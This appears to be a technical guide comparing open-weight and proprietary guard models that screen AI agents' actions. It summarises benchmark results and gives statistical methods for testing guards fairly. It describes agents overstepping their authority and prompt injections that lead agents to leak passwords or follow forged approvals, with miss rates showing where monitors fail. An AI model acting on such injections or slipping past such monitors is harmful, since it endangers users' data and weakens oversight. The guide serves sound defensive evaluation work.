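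The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe success and halted another unsafe run, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it. Three changed outcomes in 45 tasks could easily be due to chance. The guard's result on the 21 unsafe actions was a good guide to its effect on this agent, but its 79.9% accuracy on single actions was not.

### One guard with two very different scores

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeAction. A quick check first approves actions that are plainly part of the task. Any other action goes to a longer analysis, in which the model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts the result and decides whether the action serves the user's request. If it doesn't, the agent receives the analysis and proposes a different action.

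The team tested it on MisActBench, its own collection of 2,264 actions by computer-use agents. Annotators had labelled each action as aligned or misaligned with the user's request. Of the 1,000 misaligned actions, 562 followed malicious instructions on the screen, 210 did unintended harm and 228 were merely irrelevant. Agents rarely do serious unintended harm on their own, so the team created many of the unintended-harm cases by adding an unwanted step to a normal run, such as deleting a video after extracting its subtitles.

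DeAction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 84.1% accurate on MisActBench. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan ran the same combination on OSGuard and got 58.0%. They conclude that it transfers less effectively to the unsafe actions in OSGuard.

Most of the 26-point fall comes from a difference in labels. MisActBench has two and OSGuard has three, so on OSGuard a guard is marked wrong if it labels an unsafe action "unrelated", even though either label would stop the action in use. If those two labels are counted as one, DeAction's accuracy on OSGuard is about 81%. Its decisions to stop or allow an action transferred well. It stopped 74% of misaligned actions and 8% of aligned ones on MisActBench, compared with about 78% and 9% on OSGuard. Its ability to name the problem did not transfer well, but was weak to begin with. When Ning and colleagues asked DeAction to classify the misaligned actions it had flagged,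 it correctly identified only 49% of those that did unintended harm.

On the same Claude model, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's simpler prompt scored two points higher than DeAction with three labels, but it stopped 30% of allowed actions, while DeAction stopped 9%. Many operators would accept DeAction's slightly lower catch rate to get far fewer interruptions, although the published figures do not show how many of the actions DeAction let through were unsafe and how many were merely unrelated.

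A score of 84% on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of the score on another, even when the guard behaves much the same on both. A reader who compares an open guard's score from one paper with a proprietary guard's score from another could mistake a difference in the benchmarks' labels for a difference in the guards' ability.

### An open model inside the same guard

Ning and colleagues also ran DeAction on four models, one of them open-weight. All four received the same prompts and judged the same actions, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons of open and proprietary models as guards for agents.

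| Model running DeAction | Access | Misaligned actions caught | Aligned actions flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Proprietary | 76.8% | 7% | 85.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Proprietary | 74.0% | 8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Proprietary | 86.4% | 25% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Open weights | 63.3% | 12% | 76.9% |

The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall. Qwen3-VL-32B caught fewer misaligned actions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and raised more false alarms, so Claude's higher recall cannot come from stricter flagging. At Claude's lower false-alarm rate, Qwen would catch even fewer, so the gap in recall would be at least 11 points. The comparison with GPT-5.1 Instant is less clear, because it caught many more misaligned actions than Qwen but also flagged twice as many aligned ones.

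This result covers only one open-weight model, which has 32 billion parameters. The study did not include the much larger open-weight models that exist, so the result may overstate how much accuracy an operator with enough hardware to run them would lose by not using a proprietary guard.

The choice of prompts affected accuracy at least as much as the choice of model. Ning and colleagues adapted two earlier methods, Task Shield and InferAct, to the same test. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 67.8% with Task Shield, 9 points below Qwen3-VL-32B with DeAction. Part of DeAction's advantage is that its prompts closely follow the annotators' rules. For example, they specify that even trying to close a pop-up advertisement departs from the user's request, a rule that a model would be unlikely to guess.

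DeAction helped working agents far more than the Gemini guard did in OSGuard. With GPT-5.1 Instant as its judge, it cut the success rate of attacks on a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent from 60% to 6% across 50 tasks. For an agent built on the open-weight OpenCUA-72B, the rate fell from 32% to 2%. On tasks without attacks, the Claude agent's task success rate fell by about two percentage points and the OpenCUA agent's rose slightly.

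The two live tests probably gave different results because their hazards differed. These 50 tasks involved malicious instructions on the screen, which a guard can look for directly, whereas OSGuard's modified tasks contain none. DeAction caught 90% of actions that followed malicious instructions, 74% of those that did unintended harm and 68% of irrelevant ones. The 50-task test did not use an open-weight model as the guard, so it does not show whether the Qwen version would protect an agent as well.

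The guard took about 7 of the 28 seconds in an average step. Its quick check approved 45% of actions without further analysis. In a separate test on 566 actions, moving the quick check and the summaries of earlier steps to the cheaper GPT-5 mini cut cost by 65% without reducing accuracy. Moving the longer analysis to GPT-5 mini instead lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 77.7%.

### Predicting what a click will do

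A guard for web browsing can also judge how serious an action's consequences would be, whatever the user asked for. For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators explored 193 real websites and labeled 4,939 actions "safe", "low" or "high". "Safe" covers actions with no lasting effect, such as opening another page. "Low" covers small, reversible changes, such as adding an item to a basket, and "high" covers significant or irreversible ones, such as posting a review or sending an email.

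These labels show which actions deserve a person's confirmation, not which are harmful. In the customer-list example, a guard that follows them would mark every outgoing email as high-risk, whether or not the thread behind it was forged. The employee would get a chance to notice the fraud, but would also be asked to approve every ordinary reply.

Zheng and colleagues gave several models the definitions and examples of the three labels. They also trained four small open models on 1,982 of the labelled actions, two using screenshots and two using the page's text and structure. The table shows results for models that received screenshots. "New websites" are sites that were not in the training data, although it included others of the same general kind. "New fields" are social media and entertainment, which the team left out of the training data entirely.

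| Guard | Access | New websites, accuracy | New websites, high-risk caught | New fields, accuracy | New fields, high-risk caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | Open weights | 87.8% | 90.2% | 75.2% | 66.8% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | Open weights | 81.8% | 90.2% | 71.5% | 68.8% |
| o3 | Proprietary | 54.9% | 50.8% | 62.0% | 38.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Proprietary | 54.2% | 51.2% | 55.9% | 38.1% |
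| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 50.2% | 47.5% | 60.6% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Proprietary | 58.4% | 79.5% | 45.9% | 66.3% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | Open weights | 42.8% | 21.1% | 38.3% | 22.3% |

On new websites, the trained 7-billion-parameter guard was 29 points more accurate than the best proprietary model in the table. Without training, the same open model did worse than every proprietary model there. The lead therefore comes from the training data rather than the open weights, though an operator needs access to the weights to train a model this way.

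The trained guards' lead was much smaller in new fields. There, GPT-4o reached 69.2% when given the page's text and structure, 6 points behind the best trained guard, and did worse with a screenshot. GPT-4o-mini caught almost exactly as many high-risk actions as the trained 7-billion-parameter guard, but its overall accuracy was 29 points lower because it misjudged many of the other actions. A trained guard would be more useful for an agent that uses a few familiar sites than for one that browses freely.

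The proprietary models are now old, and newer ones might understand web pages much better. Zheng and colleagues do not recommend even their own guards for high-stakes use. They point out that a guard with 95% recall would miss one risky action in 20, and that recall for purchases or legal commitments should be close to 100%.

### Instructions planted in web pages

A guard can check each web page for instructions aimed at the agent, rather than judge the agent's next action. An attacker might add a line to a product page telling the agent to reveal the user's password. This is prompt injection, and the malicious tool outputs in TraceSafe are another example of it.

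In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained two open guards, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to detect it. Both are versions of the open-weight Qwen3-VL. The guard receives the user's request, a screenshot and the page's text, and runs while the agent decides what to do next. If it flags the page, the software asks the user whether to continue.

GPT-5 generated the training websites, which covered 164 topics in 230 visual styles, and the team inserted instructions from a public collection at random places in some of them. GPT-5 also wrote examples of the reasoning that the guards should follow. Operators do not need this proprietary model to run the open guards.

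The first results are for 1,000 pages, half with planted instructions, that the team made the same way as the training pages.

| Guard | Access | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard (8B) | Open weights, trained | 98.4% | 0% | 99.2% |
| WebAgentGuard (4B) | Open weights, trained | 96.8% | 0.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Proprietary | 49.8% | 0% | 74.9% |
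| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 40.2% | 0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL (4B) | Open weights, untrained | 17.2% | 0% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | Open weights, untrained | 6.4% | 0% | 53.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | Open weights, specialised | 93.4% | 81% | 56.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Open weights, specialised | 2.6% | 1% | 50.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (11B) | Open weights, specialised | 1.4% | 2% | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 did best among the proprietary models but missed half of the attacks. Prompt Guard 1, a small detector from Meta, caught nearly all the attacks, but only because it flagged most pages, whether or not they contained an attack. The other existing guards caught almost none.

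These figures exaggerate the value of training, because the test pages came from the same process as the training pages. The planted instructions are also mostly everyday chatbot requests, so a guard that looks for harmful content, such as Llama Guard, has little basis for flagging them.

The transfer tests use attacks that other researchers designed. One test places deceptive pop-ups on popular websites and also includes clean pages. VPI-Bench and EIA, two public collections of attacks on web agents, contain only attacks, so they cannot be used to measure a guard's false-alarm rate.

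| Guard | Pop-ups, recall | Pop-ups, precision | VPI-Bench, recall | EIA, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard (8B) | 90.2% | 91.3% | 87.6% | 93.7% |
| WebAgentGuard (4B) | 70.6% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.1% | 100.0% | 69.6% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.3% | 99.9% | 78.4% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-VL (4B), untrained | 44.0% | 97.0% | 40.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B), untrained | 22.6% | 99.1% | 42.2% | 44.9% |
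| Llama Guard 3 Vision (11B) | 4.0% | 45.3% | 69.0% | 21.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 2.1% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 92.8% |

The trained guards still did well, but they were no longer the best on every test. GPT-4.1 caught more EIA attacks than either of them and more pop-ups than the smaller one. Existing guards were inconsistent. Prompt Guard 2 caught 93% of the EIA attacks but none of the pop-ups, so an operator who tested it only on EIA would have overestimated it.

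The pop-up results also depend on how common attacks are. Nearly half of the pages in the test carry an attack, and the larger WebAgentGuard has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-4.1, 90.7% to 88.9%. But WebAgentGuard's precision implies that it flagged about 8% of clean pages, whereas GPT-4.1 flagged none. If 1% of pages carried an attack, only about 10% of WebAgentGuard's flags would be correct. An operator might then prefer GPT-4.1, even though it would miss twice as many attacks.

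False alarms also add up over a task. If errors were independent, a guard that flags 8% of clean pages would interrupt more than half of ten-page tasks. But Chen and colleagues found that adding the larger guard to agents only slightly reduced the number of tasks they completed on WebArena, a set of harmless browsing tasks, so the guard's false-alarm rate was probably lower on those sites. The reduction was even smaller when a user could confirm once that a flagged page was harmless.

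The trained guards protected working agents better than GPT-4o did. On a test version of Amazon's website, 96.5% of attacks on an unguarded Gemini 2.0 Pro agent succeeded. Using GPT-4o as the guard cut this to 22.8%, and each of the two trained guards cut it to zero. Results on the other two sites were similar. The team did not test GPT-4.1 as a guard for working agents, although it had caught more attacks than GPT-4o in three of the four detection tests.

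### Commands in coding agents

A coding agent works through a terminal, where one short command can delete a project or publish a password. Before auto mode, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who approve actions all day stop paying attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a proprietary classifier makes these decisions instead. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

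gu-log (2026) summarises the error rates Anthropic has published for this classifier. The classifier works in stages, and later processing overturns many of the first stage's flags.

| Test material | Error | First stage alone | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

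On 10,000 calls, the whole process raises about 40 false alarms, compared with 850 for the first stage alone, but it misses more of the actions it should stop. Most developers would probably accept this, since the first stage alone would interrupt one call in 12. The 17% miss rate is the more relevant one because it comes from real agent actions, but with only 52 examples, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

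A harder test, described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gave much worse results. It stress-tested auto mode on 128 scenarios that varied in how much the request could affect and how risky the environment was. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and took 253 actions. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81.0%) and stopped 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). Claude Opus judged which actions were acceptable, and people checked its judgements.

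The two miss rates are compatible because the testers designed their scenarios to be difficult, and each required a judgment about how much authority the user had meant to give. A developer can expect auto mode to do better on routine work than it did in these scenarios, but should not rely on the 17% figure when a request is vague and the agent has access to shared systems.

Customer reports are weak evidence of accuracy. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer's team found that auto mode had denied an action in roughly 10% of the team's sessions since mid-May 2026. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, about 10% of sessions with 26 calls would include a wrongful denial even if the agent never did anything wrong. The figure would be stronger evidence if the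 team had checked how many of the denials were justified.

None of these results compares auto mode with an open-weight guard on the same actions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes a closely related comparison, testing how well models choose the permissions an agent needs for a task. RoBERTa-large, a small open model trained for this purpose, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku, a proprietary model given a few examples in its prompt, did so in 11%.

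The researchers then varied the settings of both models and compared the risk from unnecessary permissions with the share of tasks that went through automatically. For shares up to 84%, the small open model could match Claude Haiku at lower risk. Only Claude Haiku could reach higher shares, between 86% and 90%. The better choice therefore depends on how often the operator can tolerate a task failing for lack of a permission. This result may not apply to judging commands, which requires predicting what a specific line of code will do.

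## Running a fair comparison of your own

Published comparisons rarely use an operator's own policy, its tools and the models it could deploy. Most of the work in running such a comparison is preparing the test material, and many of the mistakes that spoil it happen before any guard runs.

### Writing the policy and collecting actions

The policy comes first, because both the labels and the guards' prompts depend on it. It should be specific enough that two people reading the same trajectory would apply it the same way. An example is the rule that customer records may leave the company only if the employee has confirmed the recipient that day. With a rule against "inappropriate" sharing, each person would have to guess what counts as inappropriate.

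A vague policy can make judges disagree. In *ChannelGuard*, a study of attacks on teams of AI agents, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judge the same outputs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On outputs from GPT-5 agents, kappa was 0.90 with the main instructions and 0.06 with a vaguer version. On outputs from two open models, kappa fell only to 0.73 and 0.77 with the vaguer version, so it is hard to predict how much vague wording will reduce agreement.

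The tester then collects safe and harmful actions. The safe ones should be a random sample of what the agent really does, since false-alarm rates vary with the material. Harmful actions are too rare to collect this way, so the tester has to construct most of them, for instance by forging the employee's approval in a real email thread. Each constructed case needs a safe counterpart with the same tool call in a context where the policy allows it. Otherwise, a guard can score well by responding to a habit of the person who wrote the attacks, such as always inventing the same kind of address. Keeping any real incidents as a separate group helps reveal this problem, since one sign of it is that the guard catches nearly all the constructed attacks but few of the real incidents.

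Someone also has to label the real actions rather than assume they are safe. If 0.1% of actions are harmful, a sample of 3,000 contains about three, so a guard with 30 apparent false alarms might have been right about three of them.

### Labelling without the models' answers

At least two people should label each action independently. They should see the same trajectory that the guards will receive, but not any guard's verdict, because people tend to accept a verdict they are shown.

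*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ObligationBench, which tests whether guards notice safety steps that an agent has left undone, such as deleting a plaintext copy of customer records after using it. GPT-5.6-Sol drafted the labels, and two software engineers reviewed and corrected them. Before discussing their differences, the engineers agreed on the complete set of labels for 82.2% of the benchmark's records. They would probably have agreed less often if they hadn't started from the same draft.

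Raw agreement can also look high when harm is rare. Kappa corrects for this with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people agree on 90% of actions and each calls half of all actions harmful, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each calls only 10% harmful, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.44, which is too low to support a comparison of guards that differ by a few points.

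When kappa is low, the tester should read the disputed cases, rewrite the policy and label a fresh sample. Dropping the disputed cases is quicker but makes the test easier than real work. Feng, Zhang and colleagues discarded ambiguous cases, and 240 of their 360 candidates remained after the review. It is better to have a third person decide the disputed cases, then report results with and without them.

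### Setting up the guards

Specialised guards should run in the format their developers trained them on. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), for example, uses each guard's own template and official method for reading the verdict.

The input format can matter as much as the model. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 19 existing models and guards with its own new guard on 7,369 recorded trajectories. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged an F1 of 41.1% and the 4-billion-parameter version 28.2%. But the larger model received the whole record as one user message, while the smaller received the request and the agent's behaviour separately, so these scores don't show how much of the 13-point difference is due to size.

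Length limits are another hazard. Jiang and colleagues cut the middle out of long records for some guards. The limit was about 7,300 tokens for Granite Guardian and 30,000 for DynaGuard. A guard cannot flag a step that the software has removed from its input. The sign of this problem is that one guard misses more as records get longer, but the others do not.

The tester should improve each prompted guard's prompt on a separate development set, then keep it fixed during the test. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) automated this step with software that analysed the guard's failures, proposed changes to the prompt and checked them on separate development data. They optimised the prompts for one open-weight model, Gemma-4-26B. A different model given those prompts would be at a disadvantage, so for a fair comparison the tester should make the same number of attempts to improve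 each guard's prompt.

The tester should also set thresholds on data separate from the test set, and keep all actions from one task in the same set. Otherwise the threshold is tuned on near-copies of the test items. If the false-alarm rate in the final run is well above the chosen limit, the tuning data probably did not resemble the test data.

A team comparing guards should tune the threshold of every guard or leave them all as released. *Agent Safety From Within* reports that calibration improved all the guards it tested, so if a team tunes only its favourite, part of the gap it measures will come from the tuning.

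### Running the test and reading the errors

The tester should save every raw output, because some will contain no readable verdict. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of when models refuse, used the WildGuard model to identify refusals. The study's software counted any output without the expected words as "not a refusal" and kept no separate record of these cases, so nobody can correct the result.

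A guard's measured recall also depends on how the tester scores its refusals. Suppose a proprietary guard flags 255 of 300 harmful actions, allows 25 and refuses to process 20. Its recall is 91.1% if the tester drops the refusals, 85.0% if they count as misses and 91.7% if they count as flags. *JMed48k* (2026), a medical exam benchmark, scores refusals and unreadable answers as wrong so that a model cannot raise its score by skipping difficult questions. That rule makes sense for an exam, but it is better to score a guard's refusals according to what the operator's software would do with them. If the software blocks any action without a clear verdict, a refusal counts as a flag, which is correct for a harmful action and a false alarm for a safe one.

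Guards may also give different verdicts on the same action from one run to the next. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, could reduce this variation, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test. Averaging several runs is safer. In Miller's example, running every question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, but no number of repeats could reduce it by more than two thirds because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

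The last step is to sort the errors by type of harm, tool and position in the task. On ObligationBench, five general-purpose models found 42.8% of the omitted safety steps on average when the agent took at most four more actions after the first duty arose. When it took more than 16, they found 25.5%. The overall average would mislead an operator whose agent runs for hours. The sorting should include false alarms. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes small models that wrongly approved fewer requests on some test sets but were rejected because they blocked too much legitimate work.

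### How many actions the test needs

Suppose guard A catches 255 of 300 harmful actions (85%) and guard B catches 240 (80%). If the guards had judged different actions, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 300 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 300) = 0.031.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 6 points. The true difference could then be anywhere from −1 to 11 points, so the test would not have shown that A is better.

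If both guards judged the same 300 actions, the tester can use more of the information.

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 225 | 30 |
| A misses | 15 | 30 |

The actions that both guards caught or both missed do not help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the other 45. If the guards were equally good, each of those would be as likely to favour A as B. The test statistic is

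χ² = (30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 5.0,

which gives a p-value of about 0.03. In other words, equally good guards would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. The 95% margin on the difference falls from 6 points to 4.3, so the interval runs from about 0.7 to 9.3 points.

Pairing helps because some actions are hard for every guard. If the sample happens to contain many of them, both recalls fall and the difference between them changes little. Miller gives the formula

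SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B,

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two recalls and r is the correlation between the guards' results on the same actions. Here r is about 0.49. If the guards found quite different actions hard, r would be near zero and pairing would gain almost nothing.

When few verdicts differ, an exact version of McNemar's test is safer. Hossain and colleagues found that their defence reduced successful prompt injections on GPT-5 from 33% to 17% of 30 cases. Only seven outcomes changed, six for the better and one for the worse, so the exact p-value is 0.125, above the usual 0.05 threshold. With 30 cases, a rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 18 points.

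Even with 300 harmful actions, a paired test has only about a 60% chance of detecting the difference if A really is 5 points better and the guards disagree as often as in the example. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 470 harmful actions, or about 900 without pairing. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can do this kind of calculation before labelling starts.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many more safe actions. If a guard flags 3 of 300, its true rate could be between 0.3% and 2.9%, which is the difference between a guard that staff barely notice and one they would complain about. With 30 flags in 3,000, the range is 0.7% to 1.4%. (These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual formula for rates near zero.)

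Testing many guards also raises the chance of a false positive. Six guards make 15 pairs, so a tester who checks each pair at the 5% level has a good chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if all six are equally good. The Holm correction, which *evalci* can apply, requires the smallest of the 15 p-values to be below 0.0033. The example's p-value of 0.03 would therefore not be significant if the tester had picked A and B out of six guards after seeing the results.

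### Why whole tasks are the unit

All of these calculations treat the 300 actions as independent. Suppose instead that they come from 60 tasks with five harmful actions each. A guard that accepts the forged thread as genuine will probably allow the email, the attachment and every later step that depends on it. McNemar's test would count that one mistake as five.

The variance grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of actions per task and ρ is the correlation between results within a task. With five actions and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the margin grows by √3, or about 1.7. A's lead of 5 points would then have a margin of about 7.5 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

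Errors of this size occur in practice. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating questions as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

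Resampling whole tasks fixes this. A program draws 60 tasks at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, includes every action from each task drawn, and recalculates the difference in recall. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval. Variants of one constructed attack, such as the same forged thread with different names, count as one task. For the same reason, a tester with a limited budget should collect more tasks before collecting more steps from each.

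### Describing exactly what was tested

*ChannelGuard* shows how easily a score can be credited to the wrong part of a system. Hossain and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the tool results and stored notes that agents read. In one group of 90 attacks, none succeeded against GPT-5 running on Microsoft's Azure service with no added defence, but the logs showed that Azure's own content filter had stopped 54 of them.

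The filter's contribution depended heavily on the type of attack. It stopped all 30 blunt instructions planted in memory and 24 of the 30 in tool results, but none of the 30 that imitated system messages. A different mix of attacks could have made the filter look essential or useless without changing the overall score.

GPT-5 resisted every attack with the provider's filter in place, so an operator who used it through another service might get a different result. The team never ran GPT-5 without the filter, so it may have been able to resist some or all of the 54 attacks alone. Two Claude models with no provider filter resisted all 90 attacks. GPT-5 was the agent in this study, but a filter can also distort results when a hosted model serves as the guard. If the filter rejects a request before the model judges it, the tester may credit the model with the filter's work, or record an error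 even though the request would have been blocked in the operator's deployment.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found a similar case in which a model's refusals could be mistaken for its guard's. When an attacker put a plainly worded request into an image, a system with a text-only guard refused 91 of 100 requests, and one with a guard that reads images refused all 100. The image-reading guard produced 99 of its system's refusals, but the text-only guard produced none, so all 91 came from the model itself.

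Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that a score depends on the model, the software around it, the effort allowed, the items sampled and whether the model has seen them before. A tester should therefore record the exact model version and date, the provider and its filter settings, the prompt, the reasoning setting, the length limits and the rule for unreadable outputs. Publishing the test items, as Artificial Analysis did, lets others add newer models to the comparison later, although developers may then train on the items.

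### Distortions in published comparisons

The same checks help in judging other people's results.

| Distortion | What it tends to favour | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A specialised guard has to apply a policy it was not trained on | Prompted models and guards trained on that policy | Its misses cluster in categories it lacks |
| Refusals or unreadable outputs count as errors | Guards that always answer in the expected format | No separate count of these outputs |
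| Reasoning budgets differ | The model allowed to write more | Different output limits or effort settings |
| A guard saw the test data in training | That guard | A sharp fall on newly written items |
| A tested model wrote the labels | That model and possibly its relatives | The same name among the labellers and the guards |
| Developers test their own product | The new guard | Rivals run untuned or without the policy |
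| Small or old models stand for proprietary ones | Open-weight guards | Newer versions were available at the time |

Several of these can occur together. Jiang and colleagues tested their own 4-billion-parameter guard against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the guard averaged an F1 of 88.2% to Claude's 84.2%. The guard could look up relevant rules in a library of written policies, while Claude received only a short general instruction. Claude could also write at most 1,024 tokens, compared with 4,096 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 8,192 for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. A version of the guard trained without the policy step scored 85.8%, so more than half of the 4-point lead may have come from the policies. Jiang and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these settings in full, since many papers give too little detail for readers to find such differences.

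Developers' own risk categories can also bias a test. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) compares a new guard with ten others on three benchmarks. It reports how well the new guard names the type of risk, but gives only safe-or-unsafe results for the others because their categories do not match. If the benchmarks follow the new guard's list of risks, even the safe-or-unsafe comparison favours it.

A guard model that has been exposed to test data can get very high scores on it. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one widely used detector had a perfect F1 on a set that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 unseen items. Memorisation may not fully explain the gap, because the unseen items might also contain a kind of attack the detector was not built to find. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which tested ten open guards,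 also suggests contamination as a reason for a 57.2% fall in performance on new prompts. But new prompts can also simply be harder.

When an open guard's training data is public, testers can check whether it overlaps with their test items. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found no shared runs of ten or more words, but this method misses paraphrases. *StepGuard* (2026) compared the meaning of tasks and tool descriptions, then retrained its guard without the tools that closely resembled those in the test, and performance did not fall systematically. Testers can't run either check on a proprietary model whose training data is secret, which is a good reason to write new test items.

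Researchers often use one model in several roles because it saves labour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios for *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) and also powers the three guardrails tested on it. People checked the scenarios, but Claude may still have had the same advantage as Gemini had in OSGuard.

### Choosing the proprietary model

The choice of proprietary model can determine whether the proprietary or the open-weight guard scores higher. *HazardAuditor* (2026) reports guards' accuracy on records from four agent systems. Averaged over the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 85.6%, BraveGuard (a guard for agents built on the open-weight Qwen3Guard) 80.3% and GPT-5.2 74.4%. BraveGuard therefore trailed Claude by about 5 points but led GPT-5.2 by about 6. The choice of agent also matters, since Claude's accuracy ranged from 94% on records from OpenAI's Codex to 78% on those from OpenClaw.

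Published tests are slow to include new models. The most recent proprietary guards in any of these comparisons are GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on ObligationBench in October 2026. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) includes the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but it tests them as agents rather than as guards.

| Guard on ObligationBench | Access | Omitted steps found | Records with an omission flagged | Clean records flagged |
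|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proprietary | 49.0% | 93.3% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Proprietary | 47.8% | 90.8% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open weights | 33.6% | 65.8% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open weights | 32.2% | 63.3% | 4.2% |
| ObligationGuard (8B) | Built on open weights, trained for the task | 57.5% | 85.8% | 10.8% |

The proprietary models found about 15 percentage points more of the omitted steps than the best open general-purpose model, but they also flagged at least twice as many clean records. Their balanced accuracy on whole records was about 85% to 86%, compared with 80% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Some of the proprietary models' lead may therefore come from stricter flagging.

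ObligationGuard, which Feng and colleagues trained from Qwen3-8B, found the most omissions. GPT-5.6-Sol generated both ObligationGuard's training data and the test's draft labels, so the small guard may partly have learned to match GPT-5.6-Sol's judgments about what an agent should do. Finding omissions is also a different task from judging a proposed action, and a model that detects forgotten steps well may not detect a forged approval as well.

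An operator running its own test should include the strongest proprietary model it can get and a cheaper one it could afford to call at every step. It should also include the largest open-weight model its hardware can run and a specialised open-weight guard. If the operator isn't allowed to share real trajectories outside the organisation, it can still send the proprietary models the constructed actions and their safe partners, provided they contain no real customer data. It can then measure the accuracy gap on constructed attacks, and use the real actions to measure false-alarm rates for the guards it can host itself.

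## Improving a self-hosted guard

An operator whose open-weight guard does badly in testing can often improve it without switching models. Some changes take an afternoon, while others need thousands of labelled records. The table lists them roughly in order of effort.

| Change | What it requires | Errors it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Supply tool definitions and history | The agent's records | Misses and false alarms where the harm depends on context |
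| Rewrite the policy | A guard that accepts custom rules | Misses in categories the guard lacks, and false alarms on permitted actions |
| Adjust the threshold | Scores and some labelled records | Misses or false alarms, one at the expense of the other |
| Add a classification head | The weights and many labelled examples | Mostly misses of a particular kind of harm |
| Fine-tune on agent records | The weights, labelled records and more computing | Misses and false alarms on similar records |
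| Read the internal states | The weights, labelled records and custom software | Misses and false alarms on similar records |

### Better input and a clearer policy

To detect some faults, a guard needs the tool definitions as well as the messages. *Agent Safety From Within* uses pairs of TraceSafe records that differ only in the definition of the called tool. In one pair, a login function's parameters are "username" and "password" in the safe record but "u" and "p", with no descriptions, in the faulty one. A guard that received only the messages and the final call could not tell the two records apart.

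Adding the tool definitions is not always enough. The three open guards in the study received them and still scored the faulty record in a pair higher no more often than chance. When one record contained openly harmful content, they scored it higher more than 70% of the time. Some of the failure on tool definitions may be reasonable, though, because half of those pairs differ only in a missing type hint, which seldom makes a call dangerous.

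The next step is to tell the guard what to detect. Granite Guardian caught far more malicious tool outputs in TraceSafe when it was given a list of the faults to look for, and gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when it judged one rule of a long policy at a time.

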